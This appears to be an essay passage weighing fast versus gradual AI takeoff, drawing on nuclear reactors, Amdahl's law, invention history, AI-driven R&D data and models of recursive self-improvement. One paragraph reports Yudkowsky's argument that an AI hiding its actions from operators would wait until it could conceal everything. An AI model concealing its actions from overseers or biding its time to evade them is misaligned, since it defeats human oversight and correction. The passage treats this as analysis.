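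One of his examples is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in a Chicago squash court. An hour before it started up, the pile was only a slightly worse reactor, but it produced almost no power. If each neutron leads on average to 0.95 new ones, a single starting neutron produces 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …, or 20 in all. At 0.99 it produces 100. Above 1, the number grows until something stops it. A builder who improved the pile by 1% at a time would see modest gains until the step that took the average above 1.

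His other main example is evolution. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain design that humans have, but far less than 10% of the effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build reactors, so there was no pressure to produce animals that were moderately good at it, whereas AI companies are trying to make useful machines and will sell the moderately good ones. Yudkowsky replies that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change opened up many abilities at once, so such changes exist and AI researchers could come across one.

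He also cites the Wright brothers, who he says had no prototype that flew 80% slower. This example supports his argument less, because Ader had already managed a hop and the Wrights' 1903 Flyer was a poor version of their 1905 aeroplane.

Christiano's claim depends on many people trying and on the worse version being nearly as useful. Both conditions have held in AI since 2021. Several companies release models every few months, and customers pay for models that are a little worse than the next ones. Epoch's index has also risen at a steady rate since late 2024. Christiano has therefore been closer to right so far about the growth of abilities.

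The steady index is much weaker evidence about AI's effects. Yudkowsky points out that an AI able to hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has reason to wait, because they would catch it, while one that is sure it can hide everything has no such reason. A small gain in ability could therefore produce a large change in behaviour that no benchmark would predict. He also expected the economy to stay on trend until very late, so ordinary growth figures are not evidence against his view.

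### Poor search or missing parts

The search argument holds only if people left many opportunities unused and did so because they searched poorly. There is reasonable evidence that they left many unused, although most famous inventions since 1800 arrived within a few decades of becoming possible. One way to test whether poor search was the cause is to imagine giving each period a tireless assistant that had read everything written by then but could not make materials or run a workshop.

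| Invention | What held it back | Would the assistant have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Flying shuttle | Apparently nobody thought of it | Yes, if somebody had asked about looms |
| Photography after 1777 | Few people trying, and no known fixer | Probably, by suggesting what to test |
| Maser | Knowledge split between physics and engineering | Yes with the idea, much less with the building |
| Penicillin as a drug | Doubt, and difficult chemistry | Partly, by proposing the test on mice |
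| Turbojet | Efficient compressors and heat-resistant alloys | Not much |
| Backpropagation | Mostly the idea | Yes, but computers were too small to use it well |
| AlexNet | Data and computing power | Hardly at all |

An AI assistant would have helped most with the maser, because it could have supplied both pieces of knowledge the invention required when hardly anyone had both. Today's language models are trained on text from far more fields than any scientist has studied, so it is easy to believe that AI can search across fields.

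It helps least where something physical was missing. Potter also found that the missing piece was more often a technology than a scientific fact, which favours the prehistory argument. But getting a missing part can also require search. Engineers found heat-resistant alloys by searching, and better guesses about which metals to mix would have saved them time, although they would still have had to melt each alloy and test how long a blade lasted.

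An AI assistant that only answers questions couldn't have helped with an invention like the flying shuttle, because people weren't asking for one. To speed up such inventions, AI would need to choose problems as well as solve them.

### The parts of research that stay slow

Even where search is the main delay, speeding it up helps only so much. Suppose a project takes one year and search takes up a share *s* of it. If AI makes the search *k* times as fast, search now takes *s*/*k* and everything else still takes 1 − *s*. The project as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

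speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Here are some values:

| Share of time spent on search | Search 10 times as fast | Search 100 times as fast | Instant search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If search takes half of a project's time, making search 100 times as fast roughly doubles the project's speed, and even instant search would only double it. If search takes 90% of the time, the same improvement makes the project about nine times as fast. So once the searcher is fairly fast, the share of time spent on search matters more than how clever the searcher is.

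Anthropic has already run into this limit. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

Nobody has good figures for how much research time goes to search, but one small project gives a hint. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times as fast, and that METR put the human work at roughly 16 hours for each 1% gain. At that rate, a 33-fold gain, which is about 350 compounding steps of 1%, would take some 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's work. The leading contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

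That suggests the share that AI can speed up is above one half, at least where a test takes minutes. The share is smaller where a test takes weeks on thousands of chips or requires building an apparatus. If an AI had given Townes the idea for the maser, he would still have needed about three years to build it.

The formula covers only projects that somebody is working on. Much of the delay in the history of invention came when nobody was working on the idea, and AI could make a bigger difference there by adding searchers. Suppose again that an economy has 1,000 unused opportunities, gains ten new ones a year, and turns 1% of the stock into inventions each year. If AI raises that rate to 10%, inventions jump from 10 a year to 100. But they use up the stock, so the number falls to about 43 a year after one decade and 22 after two, and eventually returns to about ten. For the faster pace to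 last, inventions would have to open up new opportunities much faster than before.

### What AI agents have found so far

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe the same pattern for a single problem. Improvements are apples on a tree. People can eventually reach all of them, while an AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own) picks faster but reaches only a share *h*, near the bottom. If people have put in effort *p* and agents effort *a*, the share of apples left is

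*h* × e^(−*p* − *a*) + (1 − *h*) × e^(−*p*)

Suppose agents can reach 30% of the tree and people have already picked half of the apples at every height. Agents can then pick another 15% of the original crop, but the other 35% stays out of their reach however long they run, so two agents are not as good as two people. Further progress then depends on people or on a model with a longer reach.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent modify his code for training a small language model. Over about two days it tried some 700 changes and kept around 20, which together cut the training time by about 11%. Karpathy had tuned the code by hand and missed them all. The improvements were real, but they were mostly adjustments to settings, and he did not call them groundbreaking.

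The deepest gains in the NanoGPT speedrun also came from people. A new optimiser called Muon cut the training time by 21%, and companies now use it to train much larger models. Two changes from AI systems saved about 1% each. Google's AlphaEvolve agent did better on a different kind of problem. It sped up an important piece of Google's training software by 23% and found a better scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide.

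Cunningham and Shetty are unsure how far an agent could advance a well-studied problem at that point. They put it at about a week of professional work in one place and around a month in another. Models have improved a good deal since then, which by their reasoning means that agents can now make advances that were previously out of reach.

Mathematics is a cleaner test of the search argument because a proof doesn't require special materials or a workshop. If a problem stays open for decades and a model then solves it with known methods, people could have solved it earlier. Some proofs do have to wait for another theorem, just as some inventions have to wait for a missing part. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, many of which few people ever tried. Terence Tao, a mathematician whom Cunningham and Shetty quote, said that AI had helped to solve "fifty-odd" of them and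 that about six hundred remained. In his view, models had been good at working through the long list and solving the easiest problems.

So there were results to be found, but in early 2026 they were a small part of the whole. That part may be larger now. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many include proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians also have to judge how many of the results matter, since a model can produce any number of true but trivial theorems. Still, even a few dozen important results would be strong evidence that the thousands of able people working in the field had overlooked a lot.

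### AI that improves AI

The search argument is much stronger if AI is searching for better AI. Tom Davidson modelled this process in a 2023 report, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*. He expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and to become far better than people within roughly another year.

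The speed comes from the number of researchers. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so the computers that trained the first AGI could run many copies. In one rough example, Davidson supposes that 20,000 people now take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, which is 40,000 researcher-years. He allows for the next doublings to be a hundred times as hard, or 4 million researcher-years each. If 100 million copies each work as well as a person, they need about two weeks per doubling, though Davidson allows a month.

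Training a new model takes months, and testing ideas takes a lot of computing power. Both could slow automated AI research, but Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, think researchers could find ways around them. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives a 60% chance that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

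However, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that models that count copies imply, implausibly, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much it gets done per unit of computing on the tasks it can do. More copies add to efficiency but don't increase the share of tasks AI can do.

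### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could become many times more intelligent than people within months or years. Riley Harris's summary of the paper lists his main reasons: good ideas get harder to find, a single component that improves slowly can stall progress, physical and financial limits constrain growth, and intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it.

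His evidence for the first reason is the fall in research productivity in computer chips, but that example allows for runaway growth. The number of researchers doubled about four times while chip density doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of researchers went with about five doublings of density. If denser chips had done chip research in proportion to their density, each round of improvement would have been faster than the last. In the whole American economy, each doubling of research effort produced only about a third of a doubling in productivity, and a loop with that return would slow down and stop. Ideas getting harder to find is therefore compatible with either outcome, depending on how much each doubling of research effort yields.

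Thorstad's point about intelligence and hardware is better. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and nobody thinks computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work showing that exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting. Whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale, though. A chess rating is a kind of logarithm, since every extra 400 points multiplies the expected odds of winning by ten.

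A reader of Harris objected that standard growth models predict runaway growth even with steep diminishing returns, if AI can do most work and money can buy more AI workers. Another reader replied that the paper doesn't treat diminishing returns as decisive. Its claim is that outweighing them takes a strong argument, and that Thorstad's opponents haven't supplied one. That complaint was fair while the debate relied on analogies, but some numbers are now available.

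### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff or computing power. They find that it would do so if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of software on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have both roughly tripled each year, which puts the return at about 1. Each 1% improvement in software efficiency raises capability by an estimated 0.065 points on Epoch's index. Multiplying these two figures by the percentage increase in research effort from each extra point gives a product above 1 only if that increase is more than about 15%.

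No study has measured that last quantity, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, since 9% compounded 16 times is about a factor of 4. The engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions.

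Even when feedback is below the threshold, the equations imply that it eventually multiplies the progress from continued growth in staff and computing power by 1/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the product above. At 9% a point, *q* is a little under 0.6 and progress becomes about 2.4 times as fast. If the engineers were really only twice as productive, *q* is about 0.3 and the multiplier is 1.4. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 lies between the two, but its range includes both.

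The product could also rise above 1 for a while and then fall back. Suppose two processes each use half of a model's compute, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI cut that one's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Hardware also limits how much faster some software can get. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. And AI might get much better at tasks with a clear score, such as speeding up code, without getting much better at the other things people want from it.

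AI Impacts noted that feedback loops are common and seldom come to dominate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. People still did most of the thinking in that loop. The loop in AI R&D would differ if AI took over most of the thinking, so the important question is how quickly that is happening.

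### How much AI research AI does now

By most measures, AI is quickly taking on more of the work of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes staff copying short snippets of code from a chatbot between 2023 and 2025, and agents writing whole files by 2025–26. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though the company's own models made the ratings. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

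The programmer Simon Willison reproduces an OpenAI chart of what its typical researcher spends on coding agents each day. Spending stays near zero in February and reaches roughly $600 a day by late August, with most of the rise after late July (Willison, 2026). He guesses that late July was when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

These figures mostly measure how much the companies use AI, and heavy use doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. A researcher might spend $600 a day on agents that save an hour, or on trying hundreds of ideas that nobody would otherwise have tried. A test of judgement is more informative, because the search argument depends most on AI being good at choosing what to try. When Anthropic compared its models with its own researchers on what to do next in a research project, models from 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Claude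 Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

Computing power is the most likely limit on AI capability gains. Better algorithms may bring gains only on bigger computers, as the transformer did, and more ideas mean more experiments to run. The supply of computing power also depends on politics. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

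In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. They know least about how strongly research responds to better models, and that response is probably growing. AI companies could measure this response directly by giving some research teams a new model a few weeks before the others and comparing how much each gets done.
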